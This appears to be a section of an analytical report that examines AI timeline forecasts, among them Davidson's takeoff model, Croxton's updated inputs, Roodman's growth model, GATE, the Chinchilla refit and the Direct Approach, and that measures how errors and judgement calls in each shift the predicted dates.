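Another critic read the code to explain a strange result and found a problem that the report's headline results could not have revealed. If a user raises the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP and widens the gap from 10⁴ to 10⁷, AI still needs 10³² FLOP to automate 20% of tasks, so only tasks beyond that 20% should require more compute. Yet the model's investor "wake-up" happens about two and a half years earlier. The code calculates every threshold below 20% from the same two numbers, and this change lowers the threshold for 5% automation from about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP to 3 × 10²⁹. When the critic rewrote the curve to keep the early thresholds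 fixed, takeoff in this example lengthened from 8.6 years to 11.

Open Philanthropy also asked for outside comments on the draft. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a referee objected that several of Davidson's estimates of the gap were lower bounds, so their average understated the gap. The referee also doubted that software simply multiplies hardware. In one published comparison, transformers, the design behind current language models, had a larger advantage over an older design as compute increased. If that trend were extrapolated from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP, the improvement would be worth about 150 times more than simple multiplication implies.

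The same referee suggested a ten-year backcast from 2012, even though Davidson had fitted some parameters to that period. Neither Davidson nor Croxton appears to have published one.

### Croxton's two changes

Croxton, who discussed the work with Davidson, kept the equations and changed two values. He raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5 times a year to about 12 times, using Epoch AI's newer measurements, and cut the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. He reported the date with each change alone and with both. The table compares his results with those of the core formula, which has no feedback loop. The formula starts from 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Davidson's figure for the largest training run at the time of his report (taken here as 2022).

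| Growth in effective compute per year | Training requirement (FLOP) | Core formula | Full Takeoff Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 10³⁶ | 2051 | 2040 |
| 12× | 10³⁶ | 2033 | Late 2034 |
| 2.5× | 2 × 10³² | 2042 | 2032 |
| 12× | 2 × 10³² | 2029 | Late 2028 |

Faster growth moves the date by five or six years if it is applied first, but by only three or four if the requirement is lowered first. Lowering the requirement moves the date by about eight years if applied first and by six if applied after the growth change. Croxton attributes about half of the total shift to growth, which is the largest share consistent with his own dates.

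The feedback loop brings the date forward by about ten years when growth is slow. With both of Croxton's changes, the loop has little effect because ordinary growth reaches the requirement before AI has had long to help. Croxton makes a similar point about his central scenario, where AI's contribution to research brings full automation forward by only a year or two. In the second row, the model's date is even later than the formula's, probably because the model limits a single training run to 10% of the world's AI compute.

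His headline date of 2030 is roughly the average of three scenarios he built in spreadsheets, not a direct output of the code. He used spreadsheets because the website was awkward for precise readings, and he left out most of the feedback loop. He also assumed that growth would slow as training runs became more expensive. In the central scenario, growth in physical compute falls from 4x a year to 2.5x by 2030. Full automation arrives in 2026 in the aggressive scenario, 2027 or 2028 in the central one and 2035 in the conservative one. The aggressive scenario has AI able to automate every task by the end of 2026, which has not happened.

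Croxton also had to choose which input to change so that the model matched the new growth rate, a threefold yearly gain from algorithms. He left the return to research at 1.25 and made research effort grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, since 2.4 to the power 1.25 is about 3. A higher return with slower growth in effort would fit the same measurement but make the feedback loop stronger, because each addition to research by AI would produce more progress.

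### Matching the growth rates

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* relies on Croxton's work but gives growth rates of 3.6 and 10.7 where he has 2.5 and 12. The 10.7 and 12 differ because of how physical compute is counted. Croxton multiplies roughly fourfold growth in the FLOP of the largest runs by a threefold gain from algorithms, while Alexander's figure corresponds to 3.6-fold growth in physical compute and the same gain from algorithms. Epoch AI's data supported both at the time. It reported annual growth of 2.6 times in spending and 1.35 times in FLOP per dollar, which multiply to 3.5, but its direct count of FLOP showed growth of 4.6 times. Croxton noticed the mismatch. Using 12 instead of 10.7 makes little difference to the forecast, shortening the time needed to cross twelve orders of magnitude by only about half a year.

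Davidson's 2.5 is a forecast of growth in effective compute, close to what Cotra's inputs imply, whereas 3.6 fits the measured growth of physical compute alone. The useful comparison is therefore between forecasts of about 2.5 and measured growth of 11 or 12.

### Correcting a model or updating its inputs

A correction fixes something that was already wrong at publication, such as a bug or a misread source, while an update replaces an input with later evidence. Croxton reported no bug and changed no equation in the code, so his work looks like an update, which is mostly right for growth in physical compute.

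The case is less clear for algorithms. Davidson knew in 2023 that most measurements showed algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years, but he followed Cotra in choosing two and a half years, which he called conservative. He warned that a faster rate would bring the date forward by two to five years. In the same summary, he writes that software is "already doubling roughly once per year" when arguing that superintelligence would follow soon after full automation. He also put growth in effective compute over the previous decade at around tenfold a year. So Croxton's growth change, which he describes as uncontroversial, overturned a judgement of Davidson's as well as adding new data.

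The lower training requirement rests entirely on judgement. Croxton extrapolated from the AI systems of late 2024 instead of using the biological anchors. He estimated that these systems had used about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, partly by guessing their size from the prices their developers charged. He judged that they could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. He then combined these figures with Davidson's estimate that full automation needs about a million times more effective compute than 1% automation.

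The 2.5% figure is the easiest to dispute, and Croxton admits that it is hard to ground in data. He cites METR's tests, in which AI systems matched researchers given between half an hour and a few hours per task. He also thinks researchers would pay around $500 a month for AI help, roughly the value of automating 1% of a $500,000 job. But the exact percentage hardly affects the date. With the thresholds in Davidson's code, the requirement is about 8 × 10³² FLOP if the 2024 systems could automate 1% of tasks and 7 × 10³¹ if they could automate 10%, a difference of about one year at twelvefold annual growth.

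The millionfold distance matters more, and it rests on the evidence that Davidson called weak. Each extra factor of ten adds eleven months at twelvefold annual growth, or two and a half years at the old rate. Croxton's conservative scenario adds two factors of ten. Croxton also applied a percentage meant for AI research to the whole economy, although Davidson expected research to be easier to automate. That probably makes the date too early, perhaps by the year or two that separates the two milestones in the model.

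Estimating the requirement is the hard part of such a forecast, as *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* points out, so Croxton redid most of the work by substituting a new number. To Davidson's credit, he had already tested a lower number in 2023. When he reran the Monte Carlo analysis with a median requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP, the median date moved from 2043 to 2034.

New data will not easily settle which requirement is right. Davidson describes his measures of automation as "mostly not straightforwardly measurable, at least not today". Two people who watch the same AI systems improve can therefore enter 1% and 10% in good faith, with no agreed test for deciding which value is right.

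## Economic models: Roodman's growth model (2020) and GATE (2025)

There is no agreed measure of how much work AI can do, but statisticians measure economic output, and historians have estimated it back to the Stone Age. David Roodman, an economist at Open Philanthropy, used those estimates to study whether growth might speed up again this century. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he fitted one equation to about twelve thousand years of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. In the fitted equation, GWP reaches infinity, with a median date of 2047.

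Roodman's equation has no term for AI. He thought AI was the most plausible cause of a new acceleration, and Tom Davidson later used the model to ask whether economic history gave any reason to reject Cotra's dates. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) instead starts from AI and calculates its effect on the economy.

### An equation with randomness in it

Under exponential growth, an economy grows at the same percentage rate whatever its size. Roodman lets the rate depend on size:

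growth rate = s × Yᴮ + δ

Y is GWP, s reflects how much output people reinvest and how productive that investment is, and δ is a constant gain or loss, such as depreciation. B sets how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is positive, growth is superexponential, and (ignoring δ) output becomes infinite after 1 / (B × current growth rate) years.

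The full version adds random shocks:

dY = (s × Y¹⁺ᴮ + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y¹⁺ᴮ) dW

Here dY is the change in GWP over a very short time dt, dW is a random shock, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Because later growth depends on Y, a shock such as a plague or an early invention alters everything that follows. Roodman chose this form for the random term because it makes the equation solvable. He could then calculate how probable each data point was given the one before, and look for the parameters that made the whole history most probable. The drawback is that B controls the size of the shocks as well as the growth rate, which he admits may misstate how random history was.

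Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. With his s of 0.000147 and 2019 output of 73,640 billion dollars (at 1990 prices), the growth rate is 7.1% a year and output reaches infinity in 25 years, in about 2044. Including the shocks and δ moves the median to 2047. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language essay on the same work, gives a 95% range of 16 years on either side of the median.

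In Roodman's own data, world growth averaged 3.6% a year from 2010 to 2019. His equation gives twice that rate for 2019, and the forecast starts from the equation's rate.

Roodman took the model's infinite output as a sign that the equation stops being accurate at some point, and as a hint that the human economy is unstable. In one simulation he added natural resources that economic activity depletes. Output took off as before and then collapsed.

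He also argued that the equation is less naive than it looks. If an economy doubles its workers, capital and skills, its output doubles. If its technology doubles too, output doubles again, to four times the original level. If people then reinvest the same share of output, the next round triples every input and output rises ninefold. Standard growth models avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology and population grow at rates set outside the model.

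### What he released

Roodman's public archive, *Modeling-Human-Trajectory*, contains a spreadsheet showing how he built the data series and a script that reads it and produces nearly all the paper's tables and graphs. Separate scripts run the simulations with several inputs. The code requires Stata, a commercial statistics program, but Davidson wrote a Python notebook that fits the model in a browser and lets users change it.

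Roodman's release is the most traceable so far. He estimated all four of his model's parameters from a published table, whereas Cotra's and Davidson's models depend on numbers they chose by judgement. Roodman did use judgement in the data and in choosing the equation.

A reader can also catch mistakes. Roodman's essay gives a 1 in 100 million chance that a world starting in 10,000 BCE never takes off, but the table it cites gives 1.63 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 6 billion. The standard error below that figure is 1.06 × 10⁻⁸, roughly 1 in 100 million, so he may have copied the wrong line. The mistake does not affect the 2047 date.

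### Where the ancient numbers come from

Output is population times income per person. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplied 4 million people by $400, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence, and got $1.6 billion. His population figures up to 1400 come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. He used Maddison's income estimates for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and filled the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population.

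Roodman points out that this assumption has at least one awkward result. In his series, world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, but historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death because fewer people shared the same land.

Roodman's preferred series has 36 data points, 21 of them from before 1500. He gave the oldest points about a third of the weight of modern ones, using uncertainty ranges from a climate-modelling database that run from 1% for the year 2000 to 100% for 10,000 BCE.

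In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel doubted that such numbers could support any claim about the shape of early growth. He wrote nearly all of the essay before Roodman's paper came out, and he mainly criticized a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. Kremer argued that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the 20th century. Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The objection also applies to Roodman, who used the same atlas as Kremer for those years.

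Garfinkel thought the evidence was at least as consistent with a single increase in the growth rate around the Industrial Revolution. If so, the modern rise in growth was not part of a trend that anyone can extrapolate.

An error in one population estimate could erase the early acceleration in Roodman's data. In his table, world population grew from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 168 million in the year 1, or 0.037% a year, and then to 438 million in 1500, or 0.064% a year. If the true population in the year 1 was 50% higher, the rates become 0.041% and 0.037%, and growth slowed slightly. An error of that size is within the 75% uncertainty the database gives for that year.

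### The replies

Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra on her report, accepted much of this in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were too noisy to show acceleration. But excluding them also removes some of the main evidence against a continuous trend, because growth in that period was slower than the trend implies. He thought the better-measured data after 1500 fitted gradual acceleration, and that an account with separate growth eras needs more parameters and so should fit better. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would look much like gradual acceleration in the data after 1500.

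Roodman objected to Garfinkel's choice of hypothesis. Garfinkel had tested whether the growth rate is proportional to size, which means B = 1, but any B above zero sends output to infinity in finite time, and Roodman's own estimate was 0.55. Garfinkel had also run a regression on population up to 1700 and found a range for the exponent of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes both exponential growth (zero) and explosive growth (any value above zero). Garfinkel did not put much weight on this result, given the data.

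Roodman's other complaint was that without a stated model of the random errors, nobody can judge how well the rival accounts fit the data. This is fair, and the main advantage of his approach is that it includes such a model. He conceded that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, and that the episodes may be over. His own tests suggest the same. When he fitted the model to data up to 1700 and ran it forward, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also unusually high, and every value since 1990 has been low. If the model were right, high and low values would not cluster like this.

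Nobody clearly won the exchange. Garfinkel concluded that the two stories were "at least comparably plausible". *A note on historical economic growth*, on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, still describes the past data as a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth.

### The modern data matter more

The argument about ancient populations bears on how growth worked in the past. It has much less effect on the date, as Roodman's refits show:

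| Data used | Median year of infinite output |
|---|---|
| Preferred series: from 10,000 BCE, one value per decade after 1950 | 2047 |
| Preferred series with early output lowered, by up to 63% | 2050 |
| Preferred series with early output raised, up to 2.7-fold | 2043 |
| Three older points added, back to 1 million BCE | 2041 |
| Preferred series with yearly values after 1950 | 2073 |
| Preferred series stopped in 2000 | 2031 |
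| Another economist's output series, also stopped in 2000 | 2022 |
| Population instead of output | 2175 |

Cutting the earliest figures by almost two thirds moves the projected date by three years, while using annual instead of decadal values after 1950 moves it by 26 years. Roodman preferred the decadal version because short-term fluctuations in annual data might hide the long-run trend, but he called this preference mild. The annual version fails both of his tests of fit, and the decadal version passes one, perhaps only because it has fewer data points.

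The row that stops in 2000 gives 2031 for the explosion, which is roughly the date someone would have got by fitting the model then. Adding the output figures for 2010 and 2019 moved the date to 2047, so the predicted explosion was 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019. The other series, which the economist Brad De Long compiled in 1998, gave a median date that has already passed.

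Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, refitted Roodman's model without the earliest data, using series that began in 10,000 BCE, 2000 BCE and the years 1, 1000, 1300, 1600 and 1800. All of them eventually led to an explosion, but the later the series began, the later the date, because the slow growth since 1950 counted for more. With any series that began in 1300 or earlier, the model gave more than a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100.

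He concluded that errors in the data do not change the predictions much, though they weaken the support for the model. That seems right for the ancient data. But his report also claims that none of Roodman's tests with other datasets or shifted data moved the predicted date by five years or more, although switching to De Long's series moved it by nine.

Altering the equation produced the largest change. Davidson defined explosive growth as GWP growing by more than 30% a year. Roodman's model gives a median date of 2043 for this, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. Davidson then built a variant that starts from the actual growth rate of about 3% by tying growth in each period to growth in the period before. The median moved to 2082, and the 80% range widened to 2035 to 2870. He put more weight on this variant as a pure extrapolation, although he thought it less principled in theory. Correcting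 the starting growth rate had about ten times the effect of the errors in ancient output that Roodman tested.

### From a growth curve to an AI date

Davidson's main objection to Roodman's forecast was that the feedback loop behind it had stopped working. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. From about 1880, people in rich countries had fewer children as they got richer, so higher output no longer led to more people. Income per person in the leading economies has since grown steadily at about 2% a year.

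AI that can replace human workers would restore the feedback loop, because an economy can use its output to build more AI systems. Davidson thought the earlier growth pattern might then return. But the date when such AI will arrive has to come from another source.

Davidson based his estimate of when advanced AI will arrive on surveys of AI researchers, an earlier report of his own and Cotra's model, which he quotes as giving about a 70% chance of human-level AI by 2080. He put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI arriving in time to cause explosive growth by 2100 at more than 30%, and the chance that it would then do so at more than a third. Multiplying the two gives a chance of explosive growth by 2100 of more than 10%, but elsewhere he gives his actual estimate as about 30%. Anyone who cites his report as independent support for Cotra's dates is partly counting her model twice.

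In the meantime, readers can check the economist William Nordhaus's seven tests of whether the US economy is heading for explosive growth, which use figures such as wages, productivity and capital's share of income. According to Davidson, five tests were negative on data up to 2014, and the other two pointed to explosive growth around 2100. Davidson took this as a reason to doubt explosive growth before 2040, but not later.

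### The published reviews

Open Philanthropy asked economists to review Davidson's report, and the report links to their reviews. Davidson thanks Anton Korinek, Jakub Growiec and Philip Trammell, among others, for reviewing drafts in depth, and Ben Jones, Dietrich Vollrath, Paul Gaggl and Chad Jones for comments. He also names someone who reviewed his code, which few timeline modelers do.

One economist who reviewed Davidson's report praised its balance but thought 30% growth very unlikely. Davidson had argued that growth rose tenfold in the past, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise should not be ruled out. The reviewer replied that the ratio depends on the early growth rate, which nobody knows. If early growth was 0.03%, the rise was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the rise was infinite. The reviewer concluded that history clearly shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage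 points.

The reviewer also pointed out that, at 30% annual growth, income would double in under three years and rise about 700-fold in 25 (the reviewer rounded this to 1,000). Companies would have to replace equipment almost as soon as they had installed it, and the reviewer expected the owners of the old equipment to lobby against the change.

The most serious objection was that bottlenecks would limit growth. On this view, spending shifts to whatever machines still do badly, and slow progress there limits overall growth. Farming was once about half of the economy, but machines made it so productive that food became cheap, and farming is now a couple of per cent. Computing has improved by more than 30% a year for decades, while overall productivity growth has, if anything, slowed. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster.

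In his reply, Davidson partly conceded the point about the ratio and said he was now less inclined to rely on it. But he pointed out that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss 3% growth, and would have been wrong. He also argued that output could rise a long way before bottlenecks limited it. If AI gave everyone the consumption of people who now spend $1 million a year, world income per person would rise about a hundredfold, which takes 18 years at 30% growth. Expert advice on medicine, law or engineering could become plentiful without much new infrastructure.

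The reviews did more to show readers where economists objected to Davidson's argument than to change his report. The published version still makes the tenfold argument, and a footnote credits Korinek with the suggestion that a virtual AI economy might grow at 30% while the human economy does not. Readers who doubt Davidson's probability can see which steps the economists disputed and how he answered, but neither side offered a calculation that would settle the disagreement.

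### GATE: putting the automation inside the model

Epoch AI calls *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) an integrated assessment model. Climate economists use this term for models that link a physical process to an economy.

GATE has three modules. The compute module turns spending on chips and on hardware and software research into effective compute. The automation module turns the effective compute used for training into the share of tasks that AI can do. AI workers also need chips to run on, so the supply of compute limits how much work they do. The economic module combines AI, people and ordinary capital to produce output, which the model divides between consumption and investment, including investment in more compute.

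Much of GATE resembles the Full Takeoff Model, but GATE calculates the path of AI investment instead of using a spending growth rate set by hand. It selects the path that gives people the most benefit over time, after allowing for the cost of expanding quickly. The best amount to spend today depends on what AI will be worth in ten or twenty years, so the program has to solve for the whole path together.

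This makes the model more economically consistent but harder to audit. A user who changes an assumption about the last few tasks to be automated may see spending change in the first year. An outsider has to check the solution method as well as the equations to tell whether that change is a real consequence of the assumption or a bug.

The same feature lets outsiders test the model immediately by comparing its AI investment for the current year with what companies actually spend. A mismatch would be hard to interpret, though, because real investors may be more cautious than the model assumes, or the model may make automation too easy.

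Records can supply GATE's trends in compute and chip prices, but its training requirement is a judgement, as in the earlier models.

Epoch AI put GATE on a website where visitors can change the inputs and see how the projected paths of output, investment and automation change. Visitors can run a sensitivity analysis this way, but they can't check the program itself without either its code or a new implementation built from the paper's equations.

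The website does make the economists' argument about bottlenecks more concrete. Roodman's equation has no parameter for bottlenecks, but GATE has one for how easily some tasks can substitute for others, like ρ in the Full Takeoff Model. In that model's simplified formula, with 90% of tasks automated and unlimited AI output on them, total output rises 1,000-fold if ρ is −0.5 but only 32-fold if it is −2. Economists who disagree about explosive growth can at least enter different values for GATE's parameter and see how much of their disagreement comes from it.

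## The scaling law and efficiency estimates that compute models borrow

A fully published timeline model can still depend on a number that outsiders cannot check, because it comes from another team's paper. Compute-based models borrow two important estimates, a formula for how AI systems improve with size and training data and the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. Researchers who rechecked the formula in 2024 found a fitting error. Researchers still disagree widely about algorithmic progress, and recent estimates range from about 1.6-fold to 10-fold or more per year.

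### The Chinchilla scaling law

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to learn how a developer should split a fixed compute budget between a bigger network and more training text. One of their three methods was to fit a formula to the results:

L = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

L is the loss, which measures how badly a network predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). N is the network's size, counted in adjustable values, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. The other four coefficients set how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as N and D grow. Researchers call this the Chinchilla scaling law, after a network that Hoffmann's team trained based on its findings.

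The team did not release the loss of each run, so Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data from a figure that showed each run as a dot. The dot's position showed the network's size and compute, and its colour showed the loss. They converted the figure to a format that records every dot's coordinates and colour, then matched the colours to the chart's colour scale. This gave them 245 runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01. They excluded five outliers that had used very little text for their size and refitted the formula to the other 240.

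| Coefficient | Published fit | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The refit matches the recovered data much better, and most of the difference comes from rounding. The main text of the 2022 paper gives β as 0.28, but Besiroglu and colleagues found the fuller value, 0.2849, in comments in the paper's source file. With 10¹¹ training tokens, dropping the last two digits inflates the data term by about 13%.

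Hoffmann's team explained the rest after seeing the replication. Their program for finding the best coefficients stops when further improvement looks negligible. The team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made each improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped too early.

The same fault made the published confidence intervals far too narrow. Hoffmann's team had estimated uncertainty by refitting the formula to resampled data, but each time the program stopped near its starting point, so the answers barely varied. They reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best network size to the compute budget. Besiroglu and colleagues got an 80% range about fifty times wider. Precision improves with the square root of the number of runs, so the published range would have required 2,500 times their 240 runs, or 600,000.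 (Their paper multiplies by 2,116 at this step, which gives 508,000, but nothing depends on the difference.)

The refit supports Hoffmann's practical advice to train on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the ratio the team used for Chinchilla. The published coefficients imply about 70, but the refit gives about 20, in agreement with the team's other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the advice holds under variations of the original analysis. Other scaling laws may contain similar undiscovered errors. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, found that researchers often leave out details needed to repeat their work.

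### From predicting text to a training requirement

Most of this matters to a forecaster who extrapolates the formula far beyond the data, though a developer who only wants to split a compute budget can ignore it. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) used the formula as the basis of the Direct Approach, Epoch AI's method for estimating the training requirement without relying on biology.

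They assumed that if a skilled judge cannot tell an AI's scientific papers from a human scientist's, the AI is at least as competent at that work. L − E measures how much the AI's text differs from human text, per token. The smaller it is, the more text a judge has to read:

tokens needed = S × c / (L − E)

Here c depends on how sure the judge must be, and is about 1.76 for 90% confidence. S is a slowdown factor that accounts for people picking up less of the evidence than an ideal statistician would. The modeller decides how many tokens a judge should have to read before the AI counts as indistinguishable, solves for L − E, and uses the scaling law to find the smallest training run that reaches that value. The result is an upper bound, since an AI might transform science without imitating scientists so closely.

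Epoch AI took both the slowdown factor and the token threshold from a poll of its staff. The median slowdown was 53. The 80% range for the threshold ran from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, compared with about 5,600 in a typical scientific paper. Epoch AI's published forecast still uses the poll, although Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring the slowdown by having volunteers read a text one word at a time until they were 90% sure whether a person wrote it.

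Suppose the slowdown is 53 and the threshold is 21,000 tokens, the middle of the staff's range on a logarithmic scale. L − E then has to fall to about 0.0044, and the formula gives these requirements:

| Coefficients | Training requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 1 × 10³⁵ |
| Published, unrounded | 6 × 10³⁴ |
| Refit | 3 × 10³² |

Rounding caused most of the visible misfit but changes the compute requirement only about twofold, while the early stop changes it about 200-fold. A tenfold cut in L − E takes about 3 million times more compute under the published exponents and about 400,000 times more under the new ones. This difference grows with the distance extrapolated, and the Direct Approach extrapolates ten or more orders of magnitude beyond Hoffmann's experiments.

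In *Now this is forecasting* (2024), the research group Convergence Analysis put the new coefficients into Epoch AI's Python notebook. The median requirement fell from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP, and the median date for transformative AI moved from 2054 to 2044. The probability of transformative AI by 2050 rose from 43% to 62%. Including the five outliers moved the median date to 2040. A hundredfold cut in the requirement can save ten years only if compute is growing slowly, so compute growth in the notebook presumably slows well before 2044.

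The inputs from the staff poll matter even more. Convergence Analysis also tried the interactive web version of the model, which gave a median of 2033. Raising the token threshold tenfold moved the median to 2057, and assuming people are only two to five times slower than an ideal judge moved it to 2076.

### Open code and an outdated description

Epoch AI released the notebook with the 2023 report. The launch post, *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, warned that neither the notebook nor the report was "extensively fact-checked". Its author thought the approach would most likely be useless for forecasting. In March 2024 Epoch AI switched off the web version's controls and released its code.

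Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* includes a dated change log, which helps outsiders follow the model's history. In August 2023, for example, Epoch AI fixed a bug that had produced extremely low requirements in a small share of simulations. Until January 2024, the charts assumed that transformative AI would arrive this century.

The written description does not reflect these changes. In the appendix, spending on training runs grows by an average of 62.7% a year, which matches a range Epoch AI replaced in October 2023. Its rate of algorithmic progress dates from before July 2023. The formula for gains from specialised chips takes the larger of the trend and a 250-fold limit, but it should take the smaller for the limit to apply. The page also gives A as 306 instead of 406. If the program uses that number too, the requirements it calculates are less than half what they should be.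 A programmer who rebuilt the model from this page would probably get a different forecast from the one displayed. The displayed median is now 2029, and the log contains no explanation for the change from the 2033 that Convergence Analysis reported.

The page still uses the old, rounded exponents, even though Besiroglu co-wrote both the Direct Approach and the replication that corrected them. But Epoch AI gave β a standard deviation of 0.05, which puts the refitted value less than two standard deviations from the old value of 0.28, so some simulations already used values close to it. No simulation would have done so if Epoch AI had used an uncertainty as narrow as the one Hoffmann's team reported.

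In the web version, Epoch AI moves every requirement two sevenths of the way towards 10²⁵ FLOP on a logarithmic scale, because the method produces an upper bound. This judgement turns 10³⁵ into about 10³² and has as large an effect as the correction.

### Measuring algorithmic progress from published results

For algorithmic progress, the Direct Approach started from Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a study of image classifiers that found efficiency doubling every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. For language models, modellers usually borrow from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Ho and colleagues gathered published results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which effective parameters (N) and effective training data (D) grow by a fixed percentage each year. They tested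 about 90 variants and chose one that predicted held-out results well.

By their estimate, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year. The 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. Croxton's threefold gain comes from this work. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, which was used in an update of the AI 2027 forecast, also lists it as evidence.

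Ho and colleagues released their code and data, so outsiders could check the estimate. The economist Parker Whitfill found a bug, but it made little difference. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho reports that a recalculation with updated data did not change the central estimate. The interval widened, however, and now runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year, so a modeller who copied the 2024 interval would be badly overconfident.

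Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a more serious problem. The fitted formula assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms in any given year. In reality some are ahead, and the quality of a developer's algorithms may affect how much text it uses. The fit cannot separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of more text. Whitfill noted that Ho and colleagues' β was about 0.04, while controlled experiments give about 0.37. Because the estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, it could be nine times too high, which would mean a halving every six years instead of every eight months.

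The 0.37 is the corrected Chinchilla exponent. The published value of 0.28, which resulted from the 2022 fitting error, would give a factor of seven instead of nine. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons and the bias could also be in the opposite direction. In simulations, a true gain of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% when developers with better algorithms tended to use more text, and at 93% when they tended to use less.

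### Measuring it by experiment

An experimenter can avoid this problem by training networks that differ in only one respect. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements from a small modern network and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7. The total stayed below 100 even with published estimates for changes they had not tested, whereas Ho and colleagues' rate implies a factor of about 22,000 over the same period.

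Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gap to scale. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a fairly easy level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the total efficiency gain from all the changes is 3,360-fold, or 2.1 times a year. At 10¹⁶ FLOP it is only about 20-fold, or 1.3 times a year. Two changes account for 88% of the larger gain on a logarithmic scale: the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rule for splitting a compute budget. On this account, much of the measured progress came from using a few inventions at ever larger scale.

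The measured rate of efficiency growth also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use the same efficiency technique. These models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

These results come from networks with fewer than 30 million parameters, and the LSTM results are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Better settings for the LSTMs could narrow the gap. Epoch AI quotes a slightly different rate of 2.23 times a year, which comes from an earlier version of the paper.

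The newest experiment gives an even lower rate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han trained networks using public designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, and compared them on ten fairly easy sets of test questions. Newer text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both gave an efficiency gain of 1.57 times a year, with a range of one standard deviation either way, 1.49 to 1.65. This range is narrower than a 95% interval and leaves out most of the uncertainty about how well they tuned each design.

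An improvement of 1.57 times a year compounds to a factor of 15 over six years, while multiplying the separately measured gains of 12 and 3.7 gives 44. The combined saving is about a third of the product, as in Gundlach and colleagues' experiment. A modeller who multiplies separately measured gains would therefore overstate progress.

### Which rate to put in a model

Estimates based on benchmark scores tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, estimates an efficiency gain of about 6 times a year by its main method. Benchmark scores reflect some gains from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or a system that reasons before it answers. They can also overstate progress when developers train specifically for the benchmarks. Some developers train a small network on the output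 of a larger one, and analysts usually count only the small network's compute.

A few unusual data points can also distort the estimated rate of efficiency improvement. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold monthly gain continued for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

The waiting times below use the report's opening example, which assumes a frontier of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fivefold yearly growth in physical compute and a requirement of 10³³ FLOP. The time-horizon estimate comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Whitfill and two colleagues.

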